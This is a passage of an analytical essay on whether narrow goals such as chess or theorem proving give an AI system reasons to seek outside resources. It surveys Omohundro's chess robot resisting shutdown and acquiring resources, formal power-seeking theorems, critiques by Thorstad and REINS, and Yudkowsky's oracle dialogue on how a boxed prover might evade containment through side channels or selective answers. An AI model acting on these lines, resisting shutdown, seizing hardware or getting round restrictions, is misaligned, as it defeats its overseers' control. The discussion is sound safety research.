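Zhang and colleagues then tested the libraries on new theorems. On average, 58% of the lemmas appeared in at least one new proof, and 71% of the solved theorems used at least one lemma. The share of lemmas reused was 85% for inequalities, 49% for combinatorics and 39% for number theory.

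These numbers are not directly comparable with those for LEGO-Prover. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted a lemma as reused only if it appeared in the solutions of two problems, while Zhang and colleagues counted it if it was used for even one new theorem. One such use still shows some transfer, because the lemma came from different theorems in training. In inequalities, 35 lemmas had 93 uses in total. In number theory, 29 lemmas had only 37, so at most eight of them could have helped with more than one test theorem.

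The ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what they contribute, give better evidence about the cause. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the underlying model, DreamProver solved 104 of 154 inequalities. With a single round instead of repeated selection, it solved 76. Removing the grouping step as well made the library too large to search well, and the total fell to 53, slightly below the 55 solved with no library. A version that built its library in one pass and retrieved lemmas in the style of LEGO-Prover solved 61. Storing lemmas therefore helped little without a process that generalized them and kept those that were useful across many theorems.

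People do this kind of selection for Mathlib. Liu and colleagues used language models to propose and prove lemmas that seemed to be missing from it, and obtained 1,506 checked proofs. Mathlib so far includes a small, hand-picked set of the results.

DreamProver's proofs were also 50% shorter on average than those of Hilbert, a system that splits theorems into subgoals but doesn't keep a library from one theorem to the next, and DreamProver produced 48% fewer tokens. The two systems differ in other ways as well, so the library may not explain all of the improvement.

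Those savings leave out the cost of building the library. Zhang and colleagues report token counts for training too, which makes a rough break-even calculation possible. For inequalities, Hilbert used 0.73 units per theorem and DreamProver 0.51, a saving of 0.22. Training used 0.29 units for each of 100 theorems, or 29 in total, so the library paid for itself after about 29 / 0.22 ≈ 132 theorems. The same calculation for all three areas gives:

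| Area | Saving per theorem | Cost of training | Theorems to break even | Theorems in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 0.22 | 29 | 132 | 154 |
| Number theory | 0.48 | 44 | 92 | 104 |
| Combinatorics | 0.26 | 22 | 85 | 43 |

During the test, the libraries for inequalities and number theory saved at least as many tokens as were used to build them, but the combinatorics library did not. DreamProver also solved more theorems than Hilbert in every area, a benefit this calculation does not include.

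*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests more cleanly whether a library helps with later theorems. The researchers constructed families of theorems in which later ones build on lemmas from earlier ones. Their prover solved 19.8% of the theorems when it kept its library throughout, and 7.3% when they emptied the library before each theorem. The design of the families guaranteed that the lemmas would be relevant.

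The effect was smaller on ordinary competition-style theorems. Ye and colleagues built a library from 5,546 of a model's own proofs, then gave the model one attempt at each of 744 other theorems. It solved 49.5% without the library, 53.4% when shown the eight most relevant entries, and 49.6% when shown eight random ones, so the benefit came from choosing relevant entries. In over 90% of the cases where the library made the difference, the new proof did not copy any of the proofs the model was shown. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had looked for this kind of reuse without copying in LEGO-Prover and had not found it.

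### Trading lemmas for computing power

A prover can often reach the same theorem by citing a lemma or by searching for longer, so lemmas and computing power are partial substitutes. A comparison that fixes the number of attempts can hide this, as it did for LEGO-Prover, whose developers credited lemmas with gains that came from extra computation.

The same thing happened with TroVE, a system that writes Python programs to solve mathematics problems and saves useful functions for later. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found only three successful reuses in 3,201 test questions. TroVE normally makes 15 attempts at each question, five of them with functions from its library. When the researchers replaced those five with attempts that did not use the library, accuracy went up in three of the four subjects they tested.

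Reusing lemmas can also let a system solve more problems with the same amount of computation. When Ye and colleagues removed the step that reuses proved results from their full system and kept the computing budget the same, it solved an average of 14 of 60 olympiad-level problems, down from 32. Their experiment with the 744 theorems does not show how much computation on further attempts would match the benefit of the library. Building the library took 9,968 attempts at other theorems and led to about 29 more solutions, but Ye and colleagues did not test how many of the 744 a second attempt without the library would have solved.

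A prover with a fixed amount of computation may be able to reach harder theorems only by using lemmas to save some of it. A prover that could obtain more computing power would have another option, and a good library of lemmas would reduce how much it needed for familiar kinds of theorem. But building a library takes a lot of computation, and the library saves more than that only when it is used for many theorems. A prover with a long series of theorems ahead of it could therefore have a reason to seek more computing power to collect lemmas, provided that the extra power would improve its results.

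## The view that a narrow goal still gives reason to take outside resources

A program that values only chess wins can benefit from a faster processor, and a prover that values only proofs can benefit from more memory. Some researchers conclude that systems converge on subgoals inside and outside their domain for the same reason. A chess program keeps its rooks, and a prover keeps its lemmas, because they help it reach its final goal. On this view, either system would also take computing power, money or electricity as soon as it could get them, provided they helped it reach that goal.

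### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot designed without special care would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the chess robot a utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is for the robot. This one rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The goal concerns only chess, but it has no end, because every further day of play can add more wins. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent unplugging. It also has a reason to get computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. It would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Since the goal gives no negative weight to theft or murder, they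 count against a plan only if they get in the way of winning.

Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 more games and to win 60% of them, or 600. It could instead use the time of 50 games to get a second processor that raises its success rate to 70%, and would then win 0.7 × 950 = 665 games. With only 100 games left, the same plan would lower its total from 60 wins to 35. The two plans give the same number of wins at 350 games. The robot gives up playing time once and benefits in every later game, as a prover does when it proves a lemma it can reuse. If its goal were only to win the present game, the processor would help only if it arrived before the game ended, and the robot would lose nothing by being switched off afterwards.

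Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the case for self-protection to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess when you are off, then you should try to stay on. This conditional describes what would serve the goal, but it doesn't establish whether a particular chess program would act on it, as Thorstad's bank robbery example shows.

Omohundro's argument relies on a definition of intelligence. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from the previous year, Omohundro (2009) counts a system as intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies to any goal and any design, including neural networks and theorem provers. Most existing chess programs do not fit it very well, because they choose among moves and not among actions in the world.

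Omohundro also gave a reason to expect advanced systems to become consistent maximizers of a utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy. A system that could examine and modify itself would have reason to remove such circular preferences. *AI prediction case study 5* treats the step to a utility function as a key assumption of the argument. It also points out that Omohundro counts people's desire for self-improvement as evidence for his thesis, but that the many people without this desire should count as evidence against it.

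Barriers would do little to stop the kind of system Omohundro has in mind, because the system would treat them as more problems to solve. If its designers made it averse to changing its own code, it might build a second program to do the forbidden work. A poorly worded goal can also cause failure, since a robot that aims to maximize the number in its win counter can change the number without playing chess. Omohundro thinks designers can avoid that particular failure by defining the goal in terms of real games.

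### Minsky's machine

Omohundro's robot has reason to take more resources because it always has more games to win. Minsky's planet-converting machine needs resources even though it has only one theorem to prove, because the search for a proof may be extremely long.

Minsky seems to have applied the same idea to chess. Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* quotes Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. Drexler recalls Minsky telling him around 1990 that a machine trying to play perfect chess might have the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers.

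A machine that had to play perfectly and had no better method than searching every possible game could always use more hardware. Even if it were 10⁵⁰ times as fast as the one in Shannon's estimate, it would need more than 10⁴⁰ years to choose its first move. A machine that only had to beat a particular human opponent would run out of uses for extra hardware much sooner.

Minsky's original problem, the Riemann hypothesis, has now been solved. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof on November 20, 2026. The 17-million-line proof is written in Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge and Claude evidently had enough computing power, so we can't infer from their success what a system would do if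 it had too little and could take more.

### A universe made of regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) argue that one can predict that a very capable agent will gather resources, even without knowing its plans. They are replying to critics who object that nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do. They compare this to chess, where someone playing a much stronger program can't predict its next move but can predict who will win. Their mathematical model sets out conditions under which an agent will gather resources.

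The model divides the universe into *n* regions. At each time step, region *i* is in state sᵢ, and the agent chooses an action aᵢ for it. The state and action fully determine the region's next state.

The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it divides some or all of them among the regions, without using the same one in two places. The actions available in a region may depend on the resources allocated there, but the action HALT is always available and needs none. Each region then returns some resources, which may include new ones. The pool for the next step consists of these and whatever the agent left unallocated. A resource can be energy, matter or a technology. For example, the agent might be able to turn sand into computer chips only if its pool includes a chip factory.

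A strategy is a complete plan of actions and allocations that ends with HALT in every region. Its value depends only on the final state of the universe, and is the sum of separate utilities for the regions:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Out of all the strategies that its resources allow, the agent chooses one with the highest U. Four definitions then make it possible to say when it will take resources from a region:

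- The agent is *indifferent* to region *i* if Uᵢ has the same value in every state of that region.
- An action is *null* if it returns nothing that the agent did not put in.
- An action *preserves resources* if it returns everything the agent put in.
- A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is not null. If the plan needs no resources at all, it is a *free lunch*.

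Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the cheap lunch with solar panels, which eventually return more energy than they take to build. The example fits the strict definition only if building the panels and collecting the energy count as one action, since each action must return what it used. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves unused.

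### When taking resources is permitted and when it is required

**Theorem 1.** If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

The agent can add the cheap lunch to its plan without taking anything away from the other regions, and doing so changes only a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. The addition therefore cannot lower the agent's utility.

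**Theorem 2.** Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can obtain outside region *i* with no additional resources. Let *v* be the utility of a plan outside region *i* that uses resources from a compatible cheap lunch in region *i*. If the agent is indifferent to region *i* and *v* > *u*, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

To prove this, let *k* be the constant utility of region *i*. The cheap lunch and the plan it supports are worth *v* + *k* in total. A strategy that takes only null actions in region *i* gains no new resources there, so it gets at most *u* from the other regions and at most *u* + *k* in total. Since *u* + *k* is less than *v* + *k*, no such strategy is optimal.

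**Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent does care about region *i*, and let Δ be the difference between the utilities of the region's best and worst states. If *v* > *u* + Δ, and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, then every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region *i*.

The proof holds even if taking the resources leaves region *i* in its worst state and not taking them would have allowed its best, because the agent loses at most Δ there and gains more than Δ elsewhere.

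These theorems are about one agent with one utility function. A free lunch is compatible with any plan, so Theorem 1 covers every goal that is indifferent to the region. But whether *v* is greater than *u* depends on the goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that most agents will have a strong incentive to acquire useful resources, but they do not measure what share of possible goals meets this condition.

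### A processor in the server room

Suppose a universe has two regions, a chessboard and a server room. A win on the board is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The agent is indifferent to the server room, which contains an unused second processor. The agent can hold a draw without any resources, but can play the winning combination only after allocating the second processor to the board.

In the first step, the agent makes a waiting move on the board and takes the processor. In the second, it allocates the processor to the board and plays the winning combination. It then halts in both regions. Taking the processor needs no resources and yields one, so it is a free lunch. Since *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 1, Theorem 2 applies, and every optimal strategy includes taking the processor.

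Small changes to the example lead to different results:

| Situation | Best total if the processor stays | Best total if the agent takes it | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is indifferent to the room | 0.5 | 1 | Take it (Theorem 2) |
| Every action in the room is null | 0.5 | Impossible | Draw the game |
| The game is already won without the processor | 1 | 1 | Take it or leave it (Theorem 1) |
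| An undisturbed room is worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | Take it (Theorem 3) |
| An undisturbed room is worth 0.6 | 1.1 | 1 | Leave it (no theorem applies) |

The second row describes case A, the move searcher, on the assumption that its moves affect only the board. The agent has the same goal and would still win with the processor, but none of its actions would obtain it. People who think a search confined to moves cannot leave its domain start from this case. But their conclusion requires that the agent's actions in the server room have no effect whatever resources it holds. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by a region where nothing the agent does has any effect until it has acquired the means to get there. A server room could also be out of reach only temporarily.

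When the game is already won, the agent has two equally good strategies, and the model doesn't determine which it chooses. Exact ties may be less common in practice, because real players are rarely certain of the result. An agent that put its chances of winning at 98% without the processor and 99% with it would prefer to take it, if taking it had no downside.

In the fourth row, Theorem 3 applies because 1 is greater than 0.5 + 0.3. Once the room is worth 0.6, the condition fails, since 1 is less than 0.5 + 0.6. The agent then leaves the processor alone because it would lose the full 0.6 by taking it. But an agent may still take the processor when the condition fails. If the 0.6 came from having the lights off in the room, the agent could switch them off and take the processor too, for a total of 1.6.

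### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also built a small example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of *m* symbols, each of which is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent's utility is the number of 1s at the end, with a separate weight for each region.

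Suppose two regions both start as 000, and the agent cares only about the first. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn one 0 in the first region to change another into a 1, and it ends with a single 1. If it burns all three symbols in the second region, it has enough energy to turn the first region into 111.

In general, if the other regions contain at least *m* zeros at the start, every optimal strategy burns all the symbols in the indifferent region except perhaps one. Any strategy that leaves two of them unburned can be improved. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two to change that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one symbol in a region it cares about. It could have burned one of the two instead, and used the other, if necessary, to make the saved symbol a 1.

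An agent that gives a region positive weight will still change it, turning some of the symbols there into 1s and possibly burning others for energy, so that at most one 0 remains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this region to the part of the universe where people live, and argue that people's preferences would probably go unmet whether or not the agent cared about the region. This result depends on the choice of utility function, since the general model also allows an agent to value a region most in its present state, like the chess agent that values an undisturbed server room at 0.6.

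Benson-Tilsen and Soares also use the model to answer critics such as Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that plentiful resources elsewhere are no reason to leave some behind, unless collecting them uses more resources than it yields. They cite estimates that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, with another 100 million joules stored in plants and other living matter. In the chess example, a larger server room next door would protect the first one only if the agent had no use for both.

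Waser and Hall had argued that trade and cooperation are convergent subgoals too. In the model, an agent trades when that is the best way to get what it needs. If the chess agent could rent the second processor without hurting its game, renting would be exactly as good as stealing. But if the agent could get the processor in time to win only by stealing it, every optimal strategy would include the theft.

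### Why a perfect player gains nothing from a second processor

The chess example assumes that the agent cannot play the winning combination without the second processor. The processor can help the agent find those moves, but the rules of chess allow them whatever hardware the agent runs on.

The agent in the model chooses the best feasible strategy without using any time or computing power. If the position is winning and every legal move is available to it, it will win. Then *u* is 1 instead of 0.5, and Theorem 2 no longer applies. Similarly, if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists, a perfect reasoner in Minsky's scenario could write it down at once, so it would need space to store the proof but no supercomputers to search for it.

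Computing power helps a player choose a move only if the player does not already know which move is best. Suppose one of two candidate moves wins, scoring 1, and the other draws, scoring 0.5, and the player considers each equally likely to be the winner. Guessing gives an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the player's own processor has a 20% chance of finding the winning move before time runs out, and the player guesses when it fails, the expected score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.80. If a second processor raises that chance to 40%, the expected score rises by 0.05, to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85.

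Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model handles computing power badly. They can include it only by stipulation, for instance by letting the agent act effectively only once every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources. They can represent the agent's death by stipulating that once certain regions enter certain states, the agent loses every action that has an effect. They call these solutions somewhat ad hoc. The model needs them because it places the agent outside the universe it acts on, whereas a real program runs on hardware that someone can upgrade or switch off.

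They also say the model cannot show when a limited agent would start to pursue convergent subgoals. But they expect that a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates a maximizer would take the same resources if it could work out how. A model of limited agents might also reveal subgoals that a perfect reasoner would not have, such as acquiring computing power and learning mathematical facts that are hard to compute.

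The theorems therefore support Omohundro's argument most strongly for resources that even a perfect reasoner would need, such as energy to run a robot arm. For computing power, the resource that matters most in chess and proof search, the argument applies only to systems that have limited reasoning ability, would get better results with more hardware, and can recognize this.

### Thorstad's objections and possible replies

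Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines this model as part of a larger argument that advanced AI might permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad changes the original model slightly by adding up utility over all time steps instead of counting only the final state, and by letting the agent burn only 1s in the Bit Universe. The main objections do not depend on these changes.

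Thorstad finds the first two theorems plausible but unsurprising. An agent that cares nothing about humanity will not treat it well, just as Thorstad cares little for coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. Under Theorem 3, an agent may take resources from a region it cares about to do more good elsewhere, but most agents sometimes should do that. The theorems do not show that such trade-offs are likely to go as far as disempowering humanity, which the larger argument requires.

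A chess program or prover that takes one processor from a server room has a subgoal outside its domain, even if it has no use for a second. Thorstad's objection does not rule out taking resources on this small scale, but it does count against concluding, without further argument, that the program would try to take the whole planet's resources.

Another objection is that the model takes the weights of the regions as given, although people would presumably choose them. Designers could give a large weight to the region where humans live, and the agent would then tend to move resources into it. A defender could reply that the designer of a chess agent is likely to specify wins and losses and leave out the server room, which gives it a weight of zero. A large weight also may not be enough, because the agent in the Bit Universe would fill the region with 1s whether or not its inhabitants wanted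 them. Thorstad answers that defenders need to argue, rather than assume, that designers will find it hard to choose good goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do rely on earlier writers for the premise that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

Thorstad also proposes several ways to make an agent less willing to accept harmful trade-offs, including an upper limit on its utility. But the chess agent's utility from the board is already limited to 1, and it still takes the processor. A limit removes the reason to take more resources only when the agent can reach the limit, or get close enough to it, with the resources it has.

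Another proposal is to have the agent estimate the probability γ that people would judge an action not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by γ or γ². Taking one processor is not a catastrophe, so γ would be close to 1 and the agent would still take it. Suppose instead that γ were the probability that people would approve of the action, with a value of 0.6 for taking the processor and 1 for leaving it. Multiplying by γ would make the win worth 0.6, still more than the draw, but multiplying by γ² would make it worth 0.36, and the agent would accept the draw.

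Thorstad also mentions moral constraints on what an agent may do. A defender could respond with Omohundro's point about proxies, that an agent forbidden to take the processor might persuade a technician to install it. This reply works against a ban on one particular action, but not against every goal. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5 if the processor stays in the server room, and both are worth 0 otherwise. The agent then has no reason to get the processor by any route. The model cannot represent this goal because it adds separate utilities for the board and the room, while here the value of the result on the board depends on what happened in the room. Yet people usually understand winning this way, since a win by cheating does not count.

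Thorstad also objects that the agent is supposed to be clever enough to overcome human opposition but too simple to recognize or respond to the reasons against doing so. Thorstad notes that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments. A defender can reply that an agent can know what people value without valuing it. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue that the agent would lack moral motivation, but finds no such argument in the theorems.

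The objection applies differently to different kinds of chess player. Stockfish is built to play chess and contains no information about server rooms or theft. A general language model with computer access has information about both, but its training also included reasons not to steal. Omohundro's robot combines Stockfish's narrow goal with the language model's broad knowledge.

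## The view that a search confined to moves cannot leave its domain

In the server-room example, an agent whose actions had no effect in the room settled for a draw, although it would have won with the second processor. Some critics of Omohundro think chess programs are always in this position. In their view, a program that searches only chess moves will never seek anything outside chess, however powerful it becomes.

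### The argument from the search space

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from December 2018, argues for this view in detail. REINS (Responsible Intelligent Systems), a research project at Utrecht University led by the logician Jan Broersen, published the post unsigned, so its author could be Broersen or another member of the project.

A search space is the set of options that a search can examine. The argument has four steps:

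1. The designers of a chess program define its search space, which is the game of chess, and give it a goal relative to that space.
2. The goal therefore has no meaning outside the search space.
3. Strategies outside the space, such as getting more computing power, therefore cannot serve the goal.
4. So the program will never pursue them, even with enormous computing power.

The author says it makes no difference whether the program uses handwritten rules, a neural network or evolutionary methods, since all of these search for good strategies within the same space. The author also doubts that chess programs, as opposed to the people who build them, have goals at all. The author does allow talk of goals as an "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating something as if it had beliefs and goals because this is useful for describing it.

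The post also considers the objection that the search space might include actions that are not part of chess. The author answers that this assumes what Omohundro needed to show. If someone teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent.

REINS's *Final Report Summary* says that warnings about AI taking over "have no ground". It says the danger comes from people who overestimate AI and hand responsibilities to machines that cannot handle them.

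### What a search ranges over and what its goal is about

The conclusion is correct for case A, the move searcher. Suppose a program compares three legal moves, estimates their chances of winning at 50%, 60% and 40%, and plays the second. With a thousand times the computing power, it might estimate the chances better, but it would still choose among the same three moves. If asking the operator for a faster processor would raise its chances to 70%, the program would still play the 60% move, because the request is not one of the options it compares.

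If we now add the request to the list and change nothing else, including the rule that scores each option by the chance of winning, the program makes the request, because 70% is more than 60%. Its goal is still to win at chess, and the rule gave a sensible score to an option outside the original search space. Steps 2 and 3 are therefore mistaken, since the program stayed inside chess because of its short list of options, not because of what its goal meant.

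A defender could reply that winning at chess means winning by legal moves, so nothing done off the board can count. This definition does rule out winning by overwriting the stored position with a checkmate. But acquiring a faster processor could still help a program win by letting it choose better legal moves.

Whether the objection about wider search spaces begs the question depends on what Omohundro was trying to show. His definition of intelligence concerns systems that choose among actions in the world, and he argues that even a goal as narrow as chess gives such systems a reason to take resources. Making an action available does not assume that the system will choose it. The agent in the server room, for example, could reach the processor but did not need it when the game was already won. The post instead takes Omohundro to claim that simple chess algorithms are already dangerous and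 are waiting for an opportunity. Adding break-ins and theft to the search space would assume much of that claim.

The drone example supports Omohundro, since the drone has a goal confined to chess and kills someone anyway. The post even says we can expect an algorithm with such a wide search space to find the tactics Omohundro describes. The two sides seem to agree about what each kind of system would do, but they disagree about which kind deserves attention.

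REINS stated in 2018 that people had defined the search space of every AI system built until then. This is still true of language models in a sense, because their designers fix the set of possible outputs, which are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). But if a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. Some of them are chess moves, and others are commands that rent a server or delete a file. Designers can't read through all of these sequences as they could a list of 30 legal moves, so they can define a search space without knowing what is in it.

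### Planning in terms of chess

A comment on the post *Against Instrumental Convergence* on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, makes a milder version of the argument. It describes a chess program that models a win and searches for ways to reach it. The commenter says its designers could easily restrict the planning to chess moves, and the program would then find no plan that involves resisting shutdown or drugging its opponent. The commenter adds that this safety measure isn't very reliable, especially in the real world.

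Gram Stone replied that supporters of the thesis would expect such a program to show instrumental convergence within chess. If a subplan were useful in many other plans, the program would carry it out often, as programs do when they win material. In Gram Stone's view, the important difference is that the chess program "uses an ontology of chess" and unsafe programs use an ontology of nature. An ontology here is the set of things a program can represent and reason about.

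This version is better than the one from REINS because it looks at what a program can predict, as well as what it can output. The two can come apart:

| Program | Outputs | What it can predict | Can it plan an effect outside the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engine | Legal moves | Chess positions | No |
| Engine with a model of its opponent | Legal moves | Positions and human tiredness | Yes, through its moves |
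| Chess planner connected to a command line | Any command | Chess positions | No, but it may cause one |
| Computer-using agent | Any command | Much of the world | Yes |

The engine in the second row might steer towards a complicated position in the fifth hour of a game to wear out a human opponent who is already tired. Every output is a legal move, but the plan depends on facts about people, so a search confined to moves can still extend beyond chess.

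An ordinary chess engine can also affect the world, even though its ontology of chess prevents it from planning to. If it plays a brilliant sacrifice, its owner may be impressed enough to buy it a better computer.

Someone replying to Gram Stone cites Bostrom's version of Minsky's planet-converting machine and adds that Bostrom would presumably predict the same outcome for a chess program, whatever its ontology. The scenario is familiar enough on LessWrong to have its own wiki entry, *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*.

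The Riemann hypothesis is at least as remote from the physical world as checkmate is, so the example is a good answer to the view that an abstract goal keeps a system in its domain. It doesn't answer Gram Stone, though. To turn the Earth into computers, a machine with this mathematical goal needs an ontology that includes rock, factories and electricity as well as numbers. A prover that could represent only formal statements and proof steps could not form this plan, even with the same goal.

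The reply also remarks that instrumental convergence wouldn't be an interesting problem if it were this easy to solve. But it may be easy to solve for chess and still hard elsewhere. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a program can beat every human without knowing anything else. Nobody has a complete rulebook for running a hospital, so a program that helps run a hospital needs some model of the outside world.

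Commenters on *o1 is a bad idea*, a 2024 post about an early OpenAI reasoning model, returned to chess when discussing how often a system receives feedback in training. When feedback is sparse, the system gets a reward only for a final result, such as a win or a complete formal proof, and has to discover the useful intermediate steps itself. One commenter placed chess at the sparse end of the scale, with "plenty of instrumental convergence". The reply was that AI has long been superhuman at chess and that the domain gives little incentive for very strong convergence.

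Both can be right, because they are about convergence in different places. Chess programs converge strongly on subgoals such as material, but hardly at all on anything in the wider world. The next comment in the exchange similarly compares chess to a bounded, mathematically described universe in which all the convergence stays contained. It adds that language models interact with the real world far more, so a comparable skill at planning through language might produce a worrying amount of convergence there.

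Theorem provers built on language models fall between these cases. They can receive all their rewards for formal proofs, as AlphaZero received its rewards for chess results. But general language models also learn from text about money, electricity and computers. Such a prover may therefore have an ontology much wider than its task, so Gram Stone's reason for thinking a chess program is safe does not apply to it.

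### What self-play would select

Arbital allows that training might also give a program an unplanned habit of seeking computing power. A commenter under *Against Instrumental Convergence* argues that this is unlikely for AlphaZero. If a random change during training made one version try to get more computing power, that version would have to play against the original in simulated games, where the change would not help it win. It would most likely lose, and training would discard it.

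AlphaZero's training makes many small adjustments to one network rather than holding contests between random variants, but the argument still holds, because nothing in training would strengthen a habit that never improves the result. This depends on the training setup. If some action in training brought more hardware, and the extra hardware led to more wins, training would favour that action. The same discussion accepts a parallel case, in which an agent that loses reward whenever someone turns it off learns to resist being turned off.

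### A prover whose output is one bit

The arguments so far are about programs that cannot form a plan involving the outside world. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a harder case, a very intelligent prover that might form such a plan and might be hostile. He asks whether people could restrict its outputs tightly enough to prevent harm.

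The work is an unfinished dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who doubts that this would be safe. Researchers call such a system an oracle. Alice proposes tighter and tighter restrictions, and Bob finds a problem with each:

- **A sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for answers.** The electric currents in the AI's circuits also affect the radio waves that leave the chamber, and a mind much smarter than ours might find a use for them.
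- **Layers of simulation, with no information about the hardware or about people.** The AI could still deduce a great deal from its own code.
- **Answers of a few bits, delivered at a fixed time.** Alice would use them to ask which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob replies that even this answer could steer the future towards a hostile AI.

Alice finally suggests that the AI should use the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics, and output only proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. The proofs go to a verifier, which outputs 1 or 0 before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this complete system might work, but calls it useless.

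Bob worries about a single bit of output on policy but not on a theorem, so the size of the output cannot fully explain his worry. The difference is that a theorem's proof can be checked by a verifier. If the verifier works correctly, a 1 means that a valid proof exists, whatever the prover wanted people to believe. Nobody has a similar way to check which policy is better.

A 0 is less informative, because the prover may have failed to find a proof or may have withheld one. Suppose people give it 20 theorems that it can prove. By choosing which ones to prove, it could produce any of about a million (2²⁰) patterns of 1s and 0s. A comment on the dialogue's Arbital page makes the related point that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble.

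One possible precaution is to reset the system after each question, which would make it harder for the prover to spread a plan over many answers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) includes this in a list of proposed controls for oracles. It might not satisfy Bob, who believes that a very capable AI could coordinate even with AIs that do not exist yet.

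The comments on the dialogue also compare the prover to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. If the solver always does its best, yes-or-no answers are enough to recover those values. The user asks whether there is a solution that starts with 1, then asks the same about the second digit, and so on. A solution of 100 digits takes about 100 questions.

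People could recover a proof in the same way, by asking whether a proof of limited length begins with a particular symbol. This would make the one-bit prover much more useful, but it would also weaken the restriction, because the prover could decline at the right moments to influence which of several valid proofs people read.

### Whether such a prover would be useless

Alice suggests asking the prover whether the axioms imply the Riemann hypothesis. Bob asks how that is going to save the world. This is a very demanding standard of usefulness, because Bob wants an AI that could protect people from other, more dangerous AIs. Bob accepts that some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead if people had always had the prover. But Bob works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where most of the work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them, so the prover would have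 saved a week or a month there.

Alice's example was realistic. People had stated the Riemann hypothesis long in advance, and Understanding AI reported that Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof in November 2026, made with the company's model Claude. But the proof doesn't refute Bob, who never denied that a powerful prover would be good for mathematics. It also didn't come from a sealed box, since Claude is a general model and other people could examine its very long Lean proof. Alice's verifier would have returned only a 1 instead. Mathematicians could have relied on the hypothesis in their own work, but they would have had no new lemmas to reuse and no explanation of why it is true.

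The charge of uselessness is more doubtful for theorems about software. Sarma and Hay suggest that mathematical oracles could help prove that other parts of an AI system work correctly. For example, engineers could state in advance, as a theorem, that a control program can never open two valves at once. If the verifier outputs 1, they can install the program without reading the proof, so a single bit is nearly as useful to them as the whole proof.

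This still requires people to write the program and say exactly what it must never do. If they asked the oracle to do that as well, they would have to read and trust a long output. Near the end of the dialogue, Alice similarly suggests that the system could propose theorems about the design of future AI. Bob objects that it could then include a hidden trick that lets it take over.

### Theorem provers inside larger systems

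Sarma and Hay also use the word "oracle" for a component that a larger AI system consults about one subject. Their main example is the computer algebra system, a program that calculates exactly with symbols, such as when finding derivatives. They argue that flaws in such a component are not inherently risky if people use it only in its own domain, but may be dangerous when it is part of a larger system with more general abilities, which could exploit the flaws to manipulate its user.

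For example, suppose a computer algebra system simplifies √(x²) to x. This is wrong for negative numbers, because when x is −3 the square root is 3. A general AI that knew about the flaw could use it to get a false calculation past an engineer who trusts the software. A theorem prover would reject the simplification unless someone first proved that x is not negative. Sarma and Hay recommend work on connecting computer algebra systems with theorem provers, partly because reliable components would give a larger system fewer weaknesses to exploit.

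Confining a chess engine to its domain does not confine a computer-using agent that runs it as a tool. The engine still outputs only chess moves, and REINS is right that it will never look for a second processor. But the agent can look for one, and can run the engine on ten computers if that helps to win the game.

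## The view that convergence depends on the range of goals and on how plans are chosen

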